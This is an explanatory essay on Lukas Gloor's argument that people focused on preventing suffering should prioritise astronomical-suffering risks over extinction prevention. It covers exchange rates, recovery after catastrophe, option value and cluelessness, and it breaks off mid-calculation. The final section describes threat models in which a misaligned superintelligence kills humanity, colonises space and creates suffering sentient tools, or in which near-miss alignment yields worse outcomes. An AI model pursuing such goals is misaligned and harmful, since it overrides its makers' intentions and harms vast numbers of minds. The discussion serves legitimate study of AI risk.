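# Lukas Gloor's case for putting suffering risks before extinction risks

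## What the essay argues, and how to tell whether a value system is downside-focused

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* is an essay by Lukas Gloor about what people should work on if they care about the long-term future and their main moral concern is preventing bad things. Gloor, then at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with limited time and money. He posted it on 31 January 2018 and last updated it on 8 July 2021. He concludes that such people should try to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and that preventing human extinction is an unpromising priority for them. He thinks work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is probably good by their values, and clearly good when it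 focuses on avoiding the worst failures. He adds that they should favour methods that people with other values can accept, and should not do anything to make extinction more likely.

The essay assumes that some possible futures contain astronomically more that is bad than others, and that there is a sufficient chance that present actions can influence which one comes about. Many writers on the long-term future share this premise, whatever their values. Gloor accepts that someone who rejects it may still have good reasons to reduce suffering in the near term, but the rest of his argument will not persuade them.

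### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, meaning amounts that are large relative to the future suffering we expect and could influence. Existential risk is a different concept that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which Gloor wrote with David Althaus, gives the example of an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. This event would realise an s-risk but not an existential risk, because humanity would neither die out nor lose much of its potential.

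Earlier definitions were based on scale alone. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, wrote of severe suffering "on an astronomical scale". In a 2017 text quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Max Daniel set the threshold at an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

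Gloor later gave two reasons why he and his colleagues abandoned this wording. First, under it, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches could qualify as an s-risk, since enough headaches add up to a great deal of suffering. Readers found this off-putting because the label seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent the entire future, which its inventors had never meant. Second, if the term covered things that were not a plausible priority even for people devoted to reducing suffering, s-risks in general would start to look unimportant.

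One odd consequence of the relative definition is that whether an event counts as an s-risk depends partly on how likely we think unrelated events are. If we came to expect a far worse catastrophe from some other cause, a risk that used to be significant could drop out of the category without having changed. This is tolerable for a term meant to guide priorities, since priorities shift in the same way. The definition also has to refer to the difference between the event happening and not happening. Otherwise a near-certain catastrophe wouldn't qualify, because our expectations would already include it.

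### A label that combines values with forecasts

Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if in practice, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. He uses "bad things" to mean states of affairs that are bad in themselves, such as agony, so a missed chance to create happiness does not count. An upside-focused value system mainly recommends bringing about very good futures, typically ones in which vast numbers of beings flourish for a very long time.

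Whether a value system is downside-focused in practice depends on beliefs about the future as well as on values. Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, but Gloor classes them as upside-focused because he thinks the future offers more room for creating happiness than for preventing suffering. He would class them as downside-focused if there were good reason to think that the future would be very bad and that efforts to fill it with happiness had almost no chance of working. People also move towards the downside-focused end if they think that only a narrow range of futures would realise what they care about, because they then expect less from an average future.

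For some moral views the classification is fairly secure. Most of them belong to suffering-focused ethics, which Gloor (2016), in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, describes as an umbrella term for views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most such views are pluralistic, so their adherents think other things matter too. His 2018 list is somewhat wider:

- Tranquilism, which he set out in 2017 on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, is roughly the view that an experience is as good as it can be when it contains no craving for change. Intense pleasure is then no improvement on contentment, and creating blissful beings where there were none achieves little.
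- Strongly negative-leaning utilitarianism allows happiness to outweigh suffering, but only at a steep rate.
- Prioritarianism gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, and welfare-based egalitarianism objects to unequal welfare. Both make lives below zero especially urgent. Gloor allows an exception for versions in which the extra weight is very mild.
- Antifrustrationism treats a frustrated preference as bad, but sees no gain in creating a preference and then satisfying it. Creating people who crave green cubes and supplying the cubes does no good, whereas creating them and withholding the cubes does harm.
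- Asymmetric person-affecting views treat it as bad to create a miserable life and at best neutral to create a happy one. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, points out that this asymmetry does not by itself put suffering ahead of the happiness of people who already exist.
- Some views that are not about welfare alone give a central place to preventing suffering or violations of rights. Someone who thinks it worse to do harm than to fail to do good will care more about the moral catastrophes humanity might cause than about the paradises it might fail to build.

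Someone with an asymmetric view might still be upside-focused in Gloor's sense. If very long and very happy lives are within reach for people alive today, a person who cares only about existing people might give top priority to securing those lives. These views also face a theoretical difficulty. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has argued that it is remarkably hard to build an acceptable theory on which adding happy people is neutral. Gloor thinks the intuition that it is neutral survives if one gives up the search for a complete theory of how good each possible world is.

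### The exchange-rate test

For people who think that happiness can outweigh suffering, whether their view is downside-focused depends on its exchange rate, which is how many times more important it is, on that view, to prevent a unit of extreme suffering than to create a unit of the best happiness. In a footnote, Gloor estimates that a view needs a rate of 100, or perhaps 1,000, to count as downside-focused. In a comment under the essay, he puts the cut-off "very roughly at around 100" and explains that he mentioned the higher figure to be conservative.

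He gives no formula, but his remarks fit a simple one, which is a reconstruction and not his own notation. Let r be the exchange rate. Let H be the units of the best happiness that a given effort could create, and S the units of extreme suffering that the same effort could prevent if it went there instead. Preventing suffering is the better use of the effort when r × S is greater than H, which is to say when

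r > H / S.

Someone with an exchange rate of 10 is upside-focused if the effort could create 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering it could prevent, because 10 is less than 100. If the effort could create only 5 units, the same person with the same values would be downside-focused, because 10 is more than 5. On this reading, a cut-off of around 100 amounts to a forecast that effort can create about 100 units of the best happiness for each unit of the worst suffering it can prevent.

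Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, proposes a similar comparison between a person's normative ratio (the exchange rate) and their expected ratio, which is how much more good than bad they expect the future to contain. The further the expected ratio exceeds the normative one, the more valuable the future looks and the stronger the case for ensuring that there is one. The two tests can disagree because Althaus's expected ratio describes the whole future, while H/S describes what additional effort can change. Someone might have an exchange rate of 100 and expect a thousand times as much good as bad, which makes the future well worth having by their values. But if their own work could create only 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering it could prevent, they should still work on preventing suffering.

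The Center on Long-Term Risk offers two reasons why H/S might be lower than the overall prospects suggest. First, creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires a great deal of control over the future, while avoiding a class of very bad outcomes may require less. Second, few people work on s-risks, so the easiest opportunities to reduce them are probably still open. Neither reason is enough to calculate H/S, and the Center concedes that if the people who control the future care about both happiness and suffering, they could create more happiness than the suffering anyone could expect to prevent.

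Happiness and suffering also have no natural common measure, so an exchange rate between them means little unless one specifies which experiences are being compared. Gloor thinks the relevant comparison is between the best and the worst states that advanced technology could produce, and presumably nobody has experienced either. Many people judge that, within human biology, suffering is much stronger than happiness. One explanation is that natural selection worked more strongly against animals flooding themselves with reward than against animals torturing themselves, so extreme bliss may be rare in us without being impossible. If so, technology might close the gap. Others hold that the difference is inherent in happiness and suffering, and that creating happiness will never be as urgent as relieving agony. Gloor leaves the question open and regards it as grounds for substantial moral uncertainty.

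Althaus suggests measuring exchange rates by asking people for the smallest X at which they would create a world with X people living in a utopia and 100 people in extreme suffering. An answer of 10,000 corresponds very loosely to a rate of 100. But answers may not be consistent across cases. His imaginary respondent Anna would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, yet she would accept a week of depression for an hour of flourishing. Althaus proposes testing whether people have a general exchange rate by giving a few hundred effective altruists about thirty such dilemmas and checking whether those who demand a high X in some also do so in the rest. If they did not, a single cut-off such as 100 would be of little use.

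### Why a small chance of a terrible future can dominate

Gloor uses two imaginary futures to show why, for someone who wants to reduce suffering, preventing the worst outcomes matters more than perfecting tolerable ones. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, with poverty, disease, factory farms and short-lived wild animals, and nothing spreads beyond Earth. In "astronomical suffering", intelligence from Earth colonizes space, resulting in a vast population of minds in bad conditions. Nine tenths of them suffer at medium intensity, one tenth suffer severely or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness. Gloor assigns each future a probability of 10 per cent.

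Gloor doesn't specify how much suffering each future contains, but suppose, for illustration, that business as usual contains 1 unit and astronomical suffering 1,000,000. A project that turned every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected units. A project that cut the probability of astronomical suffering from 10 to 9 per cent, with business as usual in its place, would prevent 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000 expected units, which is 100,000 times as much. Lowering the probability of astronomical suffering by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would be enough to match the paradise project.

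The result depends on the probabilities as well as the scale. If astronomical suffering had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, removing that risk entirely would prevent only 0.001 expected units, and the paradise project would be the better choice. So Gloor has to argue that very bad futures are reasonably likely. He points to causes that have already produced large-scale suffering: Darwinian competition among wild animals, economic competition and failures of coordination, hatred of outgroups, indifference (as in factory farming), war, and sadism. Technology could enlarge the effects of any of these, and AI systems indifferent to suffering could add new causes. Each specific path to disaster may be improbable, but only one has to occur, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen.

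Gloor is also wary of taking reassurance from past progress. If the severity of catastrophes follows a power law, a few enormous events cause most of the harm, and we can learn little about the extreme cases from decades without a world war. He calls this model plausible but tentative. None of these considerations yields a probability near 10 per cent, a figure used only to set up the example.

The comparison so far counts only suffering. Gloor then adds an astronomical paradise, in which flourishing lives fill many galaxies. People with different values disagree about which gap between outcomes matters most. Upside-focused people think it is the gap between that paradise and everything else, and they may see even a perfect paradise confined to Earth as a modest achievement. Downside-focused people think it is the gap between astronomical suffering and everything else.

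The disagreement is clearer in a flawed paradise, where 99 per cent of lives are happy and 1 per cent are constantly miserable. If the happy lives are as good as the miserable ones are bad, the total is positive at exchange rates below 99 and negative above that. An upside-focused person would consider this future close to perfect. Someone weakly downside-focused would rank it about level with business as usual, and someone strongly downside-focused would consider it well on the way to astronomical suffering.

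### How likely is a near-ideal future?

Gloor estimates that a realistic version of the astronomical paradise, with some suffering but close to the greatest possible amount of happiness, is about 40 times less likely than all the futures combined in which space colonization leads to much less happiness. If those two groups covered every colonized future, near-ideal ones would make up about 2.4 per cent. His unadjusted estimate was a factor of 100, which he lowered to 40 to allow for the views of more optimistic people.

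The larger group in this 40-to-1 ratio includes everything from mediocre futures to terrible ones, and Gloor thinks that cases as bad as astronomical suffering are very rare. Most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain happiness, possibly far more happiness than suffering. Answering a reader's question under the essay, he wrote that extremely good outcomes seem much likelier than extremely bad ones, because a future civilization would want to bring about the good ones, whereas the very worst outcomes require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He considered it reasonable to assume that moderately good and moderately bad futures are about equally likely.

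This is in slight tension with a footnote where he attributes his pessimism to the fact that many more distinct futures resemble astronomical suffering than resemble paradise. The two remarks are compatible, because the number of ways something could happen doesn't determine its probability, and he describes paradise as a strong attractor. But the 40-to-1 figure reflects his intuition about how hard it is to overcome competitive pressures and failures of foresight, and he doesn't derive it from a model.

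The same footnote lists developments that might raise his estimate, perhaps to a 10 per cent chance of some kind of utopia if space colonization happens. One is a country eliminating poverty by redistributing wealth without serious side effects, and another is population growth settling at a sustainable level. His estimate might also rise if many countries outlawed factory farming within a couple of decades, especially for reasons other than cost, or if a major research jurisdiction banned or tightly regulated certain AI algorithms for fear of needlessly creating sentient minds. A breakthrough in alignment might also raise it if even the pessimists in that field became substantially more hopeful.

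He also names a vastly consequential agreement between leading countries on climate change or AI. By late 2026, the United States and China had held talks on AI but had not reached an agreement.

### Does the category hold together?

One reader objected in a comment on Gloor's essay that "downside-focused" groups together views with little in common, and quoted four kinds of negative utilitarianism that the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) distinguishes in *Why I'm not a negative utilitarian*. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. On the lexical threshold version, there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. On the weak version, suffering counts for more than happiness, at some exchange rate or according to some more complicated function. Ord's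 essay argues against all four, and Knutsson (2016) replied that it makes strong claims without the necessary caveats.

The commenter argued that adherents of these views would want very different things. An absolute negative utilitarian might, in principle, welcome the end of the world. A weak one might want humanity to survive and spread into space, and would agree with a classical utilitarian about the value of nearly every state of affairs. Yet a small difference in exchange rate or in forecasts could put the weak negative utilitarian in the same category as the absolute one, with whom they disagree about almost everything, and leave the classical utilitarian outside it. The commenter therefore questioned whether the category is useful.

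Gloor answered that he was sorting views by what they recommend given the facts. He said their recommendations for actions aimed at the long-term future fall roughly into two clusters. People whose values make the future look good should ensure that it happens and reaches its potential. People whose values make vast positive value harder to achieve should work on reducing s-risks, in cooperative ways. He put the absolute, lexical and lexical threshold versions in the second cluster, together with any weak version negative enough to outweigh the greater ease of creating happiness. He put classical utilitarianism in the first and allowed that some views could belong in either.

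Under the exchange-rate test, the absolute and lexical versions have an effectively infinite rate, as does the threshold version once suffering is extreme enough, so no plausible forecast would change whether they count as downside-focused. Only the weak version's classification depends on H/S, and it is as uncertain as the forecast. The reply is therefore useful for deciding where to put the next hour of effort, but less useful for judging whether the future is worth having at all. The person described earlier, with an exchange rate of 100 and an expected ratio of 1,000, would join the absolute negative utilitarian in working on s-risks but, unlike the absolute negative utilitarian, would be glad that humanity survives. The commenter's point still applies to decisions that affect survival itself.

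Gloor has since become more cautious about the scheme, calling the distinction crude in a comment and saying that some plausible moral views might not fit on the spectrum. His later writing on population ethics includes an example. Suppose someone gives great weight to the life goals of people who already exist, and also thinks that anyone creating new beings must take care not to make them miserable. This person has strong reasons to prevent both extinction and s-risks. An exchange rate between happiness and suffering does not capture these values, because the concern for existing people is about what they want, and most of them want to go on living.

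## Judging efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI

People who prioritize reducing the risk of astronomical suffering need to know how preventing human extinction would affect that risk. Gloor's answer for AI differs from his answer for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, because these disasters have opposite effects on technology. A nuclear war or a pandemic would set technological progress back, possibly permanently. A superintelligent AI with goals its makers never intended would advance technology as far as possible and probably colonize space in pursuit of those goals, so the risk of astronomical suffering could remain even after AI had wiped out humanity. If a pandemic killed everyone, no humans or human-made machines would be left to spread beyond Earth.

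### Suffering by action and by omission

Gloor distinguishes s-risks by action, where human activity makes the universe worse, from s-risks by omission, where humanity fails to prevent vast suffering that would exist anyway. Extinction would remove nearly all the risk by action because it would make space colonization much less likely. A civilization that stayed on Earth could in theory still run enormous numbers of suffering minds on computers, but one that colonized space could repeat that mistake around every reachable star. Extinction would also end any hope of humans relieving suffering elsewhere.

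Gloor thinks the risk of causing suffering by colonizing space is larger than the risk of failing to relieve suffering elsewhere. The observable universe looks empty, so there is probably little suffering beyond Earth to relieve. Humanity could relieve it only if those with compassionate values gained secure control of the future, which he considers unlikely. He mentions one possible exception, an AI with human values that bargains with AIs in other parts of the universe to reduce suffering there. He concludes that downside-focused people have more to lose than to gain from space colonization.

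### Would a catastrophe prevent colonization or only delay it?

Preventing nuclear war isn't necessarily bad by these values, because a war that destroyed civilization would probably leave survivors. Their descendants might rebuild and colonize space later than we would have. The delay matters little, since galaxies last for billions of years. Gloor cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in return for cutting existential risk by one percentage point. Whether preventing such a war is good or bad depends on how likely the survivors are to recover, and whether their civilization would carry more or less risk of astronomical suffering than ours.

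Gloor estimates an 80 to 93 per cent chance that a large catastrophe from nuclear war or biotechnology would only delay colonization. His remaining doubt is mostly about whether some unusual catastrophe would kill everyone outright, and less about whether survivors would recover. He acknowledges that the estimate may look high. He suggests that experts who warn about nuclear war may not dwell on the survivors because, to someone imagining the loss of everyone they know, it makes little difference whether a few strangers survive.

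He infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonization 10 to 20 per cent more likely, but his range implies 7 to 20 per cent. A comment under the essay quotes the range as 80 to 90 per cent, which would imply 10 to 20, so he seems to have raised the upper end later without updating his inference. Both figures apply only to cases where a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent, and colonization were certain without one, preventing it would raise the overall probability of colonization by only 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

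However, a civilization rebuilt after a catastrophe might be worse than ours. Gloor thinks this is more likely than not, but isn't very confident. The survivors might have worse values or a more hostile political order. With fossil fuels depleted, they would probably be poorer than we were at each level of technology and take longer to develop advanced AI. Slower growth might spread power more evenly, though it is unclear how this would affect the risk of an arms race. Preventing catastrophes might also build habits of international cooperation that later help countries manage AI. Gloor tentatively concludes that the benefits of preventing catastrophes do not make up for the greater likelihood of colonization. He therefore regards this work as unpromising for downside-focused people, and possibly negative where it does not also improve the quality of the future.

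Gloor recognises that many readers will find this counterintuitive and may prefer values that avoid it. But someone can give high priority to reducing suffering and still want humanity to survive. For instance, they might judge history as a whole and think that great discoveries or a long unbroken story make it better. Gloor rejects Ord's suggestion, made in a podcast, that non-consequentialists should put special emphasis on survival. He agrees that few of them would welcome extinction, but finds it more natural to count them as downside-focused.

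### The break-even point

Gloor weighs these effects by judgement, without a formula. The following arithmetic is a reconstruction that makes the trade-off explicit. Let S be the suffering we should expect in the long-term future if there is no catastrophe. Let r be the probability that civilization recovers from a catastrophe, and let kS be the suffering we should expect if it does. Suppose that extinction leaves no suffering on a cosmic scale, and that delay makes no difference.

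If someone prevents the catastrophe, expected suffering is S. If the catastrophe happens, expected suffering is r × k × S. Prevention therefore lowers expected suffering only when

k > 1 / r.

If the probability of recovery were 80 per cent, the rebuilt civilization would have to be more than 1.25 times as bad as ours, but at 93 per cent, 1.08 times as bad would be enough.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. If a rebuilt civilization would be 1.2 times as bad, then at r = 80 per cent, the low end of Gloor's range, the catastrophe leads to 0.96 S, so preventing it adds a little suffering. At r = 93 per cent, the high end, the catastrophe leads to about 1.12 S, so preventing it avoids suffering.

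Believing that the rebuilt civilization would probably be worse is also not enough to show that prevention reduces suffering, because k is an average. With a 60 per cent chance that it is 1.1 times as bad and a 40 per cent chance that it is 0.7 times as bad, k is 0.94, and prevention adds suffering for any r. If the worse case is 2 times as bad rather than 1.1, k rises to 1.48, and prevention reduces suffering at both ends of the range for r. Gloor doesn't say how much worse he expects a rebuilt civilization to be, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 1.1 times as bad from 1.3.

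Helping survivors rebuild, by contrast, raises r, which increases expected suffering at any fixed value of k. This agrees with Gloor's view that an intervention whose only effect was to make recovery more likely would be negative for downside-focused values. But real projects have other effects. Developing foods that people could produce after a catastrophe might mainly let survivors rebuild faster and from a higher base, which could make the result less dangerous. One reader replied that such foods would mainly make collapse less likely. The same reader guessed that faster recovery would leave less time for harsh attitudes formed during a disaster to fade before people built advanced AI.

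### How likely is recovery?

Another reader asked why Gloor was so sure that humanity would recover from near-extinction, since his argument seemed to assume that the key technologies would follow once the population grew back. Gloor answered that he was mostly deferring to people in effective altruism who had thought about it at length, and that he felt least knowledgeable about this part of the essay. He added that survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals and already-mined metals. Without cheap fossil fuels, they could still grow slowly over a long period, and they would not need to repeat any particular invention. If outright extinction is very unlikely, humanity would also have several attempts at recovery.

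Later research gives some support to the first part of this, the survival of enough people to start again. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has described Luisa Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on the question. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* includes a case where half the world's population dies but infrastructure and climate are unharmed. Several billion people could live for a while on food already in shops and stores. Rodriguez expects that, after a period of violent conflict, these supplies would keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years, and that tens of millions would survive after the supplies ran out. A nuclear winter would be worse, but Rodriguez also doubts that ten years of failed harvests would kill everyone. *Update on civilizational collapse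 research* concludes that most plausible collapses would be temporary and that complete recovery is likely.

The return of industry is harder to predict. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* discusses an argument by a researcher named Jebari that industrialization may have depended on unusual luck, because it began only once, while societies in several parts of the world developed agriculture independently. The post's author replies that industry may have spread too quickly for other societies to invent it themselves, but calls this reply very speculative and remains very uncertain about recovery.

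On the assumptions used here, and counting only future suffering, doubts about recovery weaken the downside-focused case for preventing catastrophes. If r, the chance of recovery, were only 50 per cent, a rebuilt civilization would have to be more than twice as bad as ours for prevention to reduce expected suffering.

### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

Many people would rather not rely on such estimates. They argue that humanity should survive first and settle the moral questions later. Our descendants will know more and have had longer to reflect, so if they conclude that colonizing space would cause too much suffering, they can choose not to do it or expand very carefully. Extinction would permanently remove that choice. This is the argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Some people think it makes extinction prevention a top priority even for someone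 who gives only a 1 to 20 per cent probability to upside-focused views.

Gloor replies that the option to stop is useful only in futures controlled by careful, compassionate people who are willing to change course, and that such people would avoid most bad outcomes anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control, so no one would use the option.

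An invented example shows how little the option might then be worth. Suppose the future is equally likely to be under wise control, with 1 unit of suffering, or careless control, with 99. Expected suffering is 50 units. If the wise decision-makers can prevent all the suffering in their own future by staying on Earth, they reduce expected suffering by 0.5 units, or 1 per cent. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* therefore recommends putting some resources towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance.

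Gloor does grant the argument some weight:

- Some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and wise descendants could reduce it.
- Our descendants might make discoveries that change the comparison. Work on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare worlds that contain infinite amounts of value, might show for example that s-risks by omission are larger than they now appear.
- If many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, the future is probably better by those views than it looks today, since more people will be trying to make it so.

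Gloor concludes that option value can't make extinction prevention a top priority for someone who gives upside-focused views only a small probability, but that option value becomes highly relevant as that probability grows. Even then, he thinks improving the future that follows if humanity survives is probably at least as important, and is more robust under moral uncertainty.

### The case that preventing extinction is good overall

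In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) also find option value weak. They point out that future people could refrain from colonizing space for moral reasons only if they had good values, an accurate idea of what colonization would be like, and enough coordination to stop every group from leaving. People who met these conditions would probably colonize space fairly well. In one of their models, where the value of the future has a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 0.9 in arbitrary units, the option to refrain adds only 0.07.

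Yet they judge preventing extinction to be good on most consequentialist views. In estimating the value of space colonization, they assume that adding a happy life is good, that adding a miserable one is bad, and that the two can be summed. Even with these assumptions, the value of projecting the present into space depends on how much each creature counts. In their calculation, a future with many more humans, farmed animals and wild animals living as they do today is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

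Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more confident about what future agents will want. They think these agents may share the values we would reach on reflection, or may care about things we regard as neutral, but are unlikely to value exactly what we find terrible. They therefore expect more resources to go towards deliberately creating happiness than deliberately creating suffering, though indifferent agents could still cause a great deal of suffering as a side effect.

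DiGiovanni disputes both the values and the forecast. The objection to the values uses a problem called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If one simply adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, a world of very happy people with no suffering could be worse than a world where an even larger number of people only suffer, provided the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Counting suffering ten times as heavily doesn't help, because ten times as many barely good lives would restore the result. DiGiovanni thinks it is reasonable to hold that no amount of happiness makes up for sufficiently intense suffering. Because every theory of population ethics has to give up some plausible principle, DiGiovanni argues for more uncertainty about values and does not claim to prove this view.

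DiGiovanni accepts that future people may well abolish factory farming but doubts that it will be a unique mistake. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong. Artificial minds may be even harder for humans to empathise with than animals are. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also give reasons why preventing extinction could be negative in expectation.

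For someone who is already downside-focused, the dispute over adding up happiness matters less than what would happen after our extinction. Another species might evolve and build a technological civilization on Earth in the hundreds of millions of years that remain, or extraterrestrials might settle our part of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such civilizations to share fewer of our values than our own descendants would. The possibility of replacement changes the break-even calculation, which assumed that extinction leaves no suffering behind. If our replacements would cause half as much suffering as we would, after allowing for the chance that no one replaces us, the break-even value of k at r = 80 per cent falls from 1.25 to about 1.13. If they would cause just as much, it falls to 1.

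Humanity might also be able to find and relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. In a comment under the article, Brauner wrote that it would not be surprising if s-risks by omission weighed heavily in the overall calculation. DiGiovanni considers it too unlikely that our descendants would relieve more suffering than they caused, but says the question is crucial and needs research. There is little evidence on either side because nobody has detected a mind beyond Earth.

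Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count the benefits of preventing catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Such catastrophes are much more likely than extinction, and could lead to worse values or a more reckless race to build AI. By a rough estimate, the long-term benefit of preventing them is about half that of preventing extinction.

Their final judgement is closer to Gloor's than their title suggests. They consider the moral view least favourable to their conclusion, one that focuses strongly on preventing bad things, is unlikely to change on reflection, and is at odds with what most people value. Even with all the indirect benefits included, they find that targeted work against extinction looks neutral or somewhat unexciting on this view, though they are highly uncertain. They suggest that people who focus very strongly on preventing bad things would do better to improve the future directly.

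### Setting aside what we cannot judge

Gloor, Brauner and Grosse-Holz all try to estimate long-term effects because they think these effects should decide what to do. Mogensen (2019) raised a difficulty for this approach in *Maximal cluelessness*, which is that the indirect effects of our actions may matter far more than the direct ones and yet be impossible to assess. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose a response in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Three of the four authors, including DiGiovanni, work at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

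Deep uncertainty can be represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. On this approach, one action is better than another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the range, and better on at least one. In an example adapted from Mogensen, a donor can buy malaria nets, worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise die, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent, and the expected total is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor buys nets, population growth makes the chance anything from 30 to 80 per cent, so the expected total could be anywhere from −60 to 15, and the donor can't say which choice is better overall.

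Under bracketing, the donor sets aside future generations, whose prospects nobody can compare, and buys the nets because 10 is more than 1. Kollin and colleagues describe two versions. In the bottom-up version, the donor sets aside each beneficiary for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the effects on the rest. In the top-down version, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can fail to favour an action that would produce more total value however the world turned out. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous contribution to an Effective Altruism Forum competition, defends the bottom-up version.

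For nuclear war, if r lies between 80 and 93 per cent and k between 0.9 and 1.5, r × k ranges from 0.72 to about 1.4. Someone who can't narrow these ranges can't tell whether preventing the war would increase or reduce suffering in the far future. Bracketing means setting that effect aside and considering the people the war would burn or starve, which makes prevention good by downside-focused values too. Kollin and colleagues add that prevention can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to stop pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

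The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for focusing on the far future. Kollin and colleagues think this underestimates our ignorance, including of possibilities nobody has thought of. But their own theory is unfinished. It can rank one action above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Their version for sequences of decisions may also fail to recommend gathering information that could make a long-term effect clear enough to count.

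Bracketing sets aside only effects whose balance we can't judge, so it would not rule out all work on s-risks. A project that would clearly make astronomical suffering less likely could still be credited with that effect. But if a project's effect on the far future is as unclear as that of preventing a nuclear war, a downside-focused person would have more reason to relieve suffering that exists now.

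## Judging work on AI alignment

A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone and then colonize space, so giving it better goals might prevent both extinction and astronomical suffering. But Gloor expects the results of alignment work to vary widely, because an AI with almost the right goals could cause more suffering than one with unrelated goals.

### How an indifferent AI could cause suffering

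Gloor expects an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values to turn what it finds in space into computers and machines, because more energy and matter help with almost any goal. The AI wouldn't aim to cause suffering, but it would have no reason to avoid it, so it would create suffering minds for even a slight benefit to its objective.

An AI might use sentient minds as tools. Gloor imagines vast numbers of robot overseers, robot scientists and smaller programs inside the AI's control systems, many of which might suffer if suffering is tied to powerful ways of learning. The AI might also simulate evolutionary history for research in enough detail that the simulated creatures have feelings, which Bostrom calls "mindcrime". Conflict with other AIs or alien civilizations could add to the suffering. Gloor suspects that sentient tools would be especially common if several AIs competed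 for control, because each would have to keep modelling its rivals and reacting under time pressure, tasks for which sentience plausibly develops.

All this assumes that minds running on computers can suffer. Gloor thinks that even a credence in this of 5 per cent or lower would matter, because so many minds would be at stake. A 5 per cent chance of a million units of suffering, for example, amounts to 50,000 expected units. He also thinks such a low credence is hard to justify, since by his account most philosophers of mind believe digital sentience is possible. Even if digital sentience is impossible, an AI might use whatever materials can produce consciousness.

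But digital sentience is only one of the conditions. Sentient tools would also have to be more useful than insentient ones, and their work would have to involve suffering. Gloor expects these futures to contain vast amounts of happiness too, because they would contain so much goal-directed activity.

An AI that cared about suffering would give up some efficiency to reduce it. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or build slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. Gloor thinks successful alignment could therefore prevent most of the suffering in a future controlled by AI.

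### Near misses

Alignment work also affects how AI projects fail. As the field advances, an AI is less likely to end up with goals far from human ones and more likely to end up with goals that are close but wrong in some respect. Gloor describes several kinds of these near misses.

The AI might faithfully adopt the values of bad or foolish creators. These creators might hate some group, or hold a distorted libertarianism under which everyone, including a few sadists, receives an astronomical share of resources to use as they like.

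Developers might also commit to a definition of suffering too early, leaving out minds that we would care about after more reflection, such as insect-like digital ones. An AI with random goals would ignore these minds too, but an AI with nearly human values would probably create more sentient life, because humans value it. Examples include animals in nature simulations made for their beauty and characters in elaborate virtual games.

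Finally, developers might specify a good goal wrongly. An AI meant to create as many happy minds as possible might create enormous numbers of minds in conditions that don't reliably make them happy. Gloor thinks most mistakes of this kind would lead to about as much suffering as random goals would, and only a few unlucky ones would lead to far more.

### When would alignment work do harm?

Some invented numbers show how much depends on those few cases. Suppose a misaligned AI would cause 1 unit of suffering, an aligned AI 0.1 and a near miss m. Alignment work takes 10 percentage points of probability away from misaligned AI. Nine of them go to aligned AI and one goes to a near miss. The change in expected suffering is

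−0.10 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × m = 0.01m − 0.091.

The work does harm only if m exceeds 9.1, which means that near misses would have to be, on average, more than nine times as bad as ordinary misalignment. A small share of very bad near misses could raise the average that far. If 99 per cent of near misses were as bad as ordinary misalignment and the other 1 per cent were 1,000 times as bad, m would be about 11 and the work would do harm.

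Now suppose that a misaligned AI would cause only 0.1 units, perhaps because it has little use for sentient tools. The change is then

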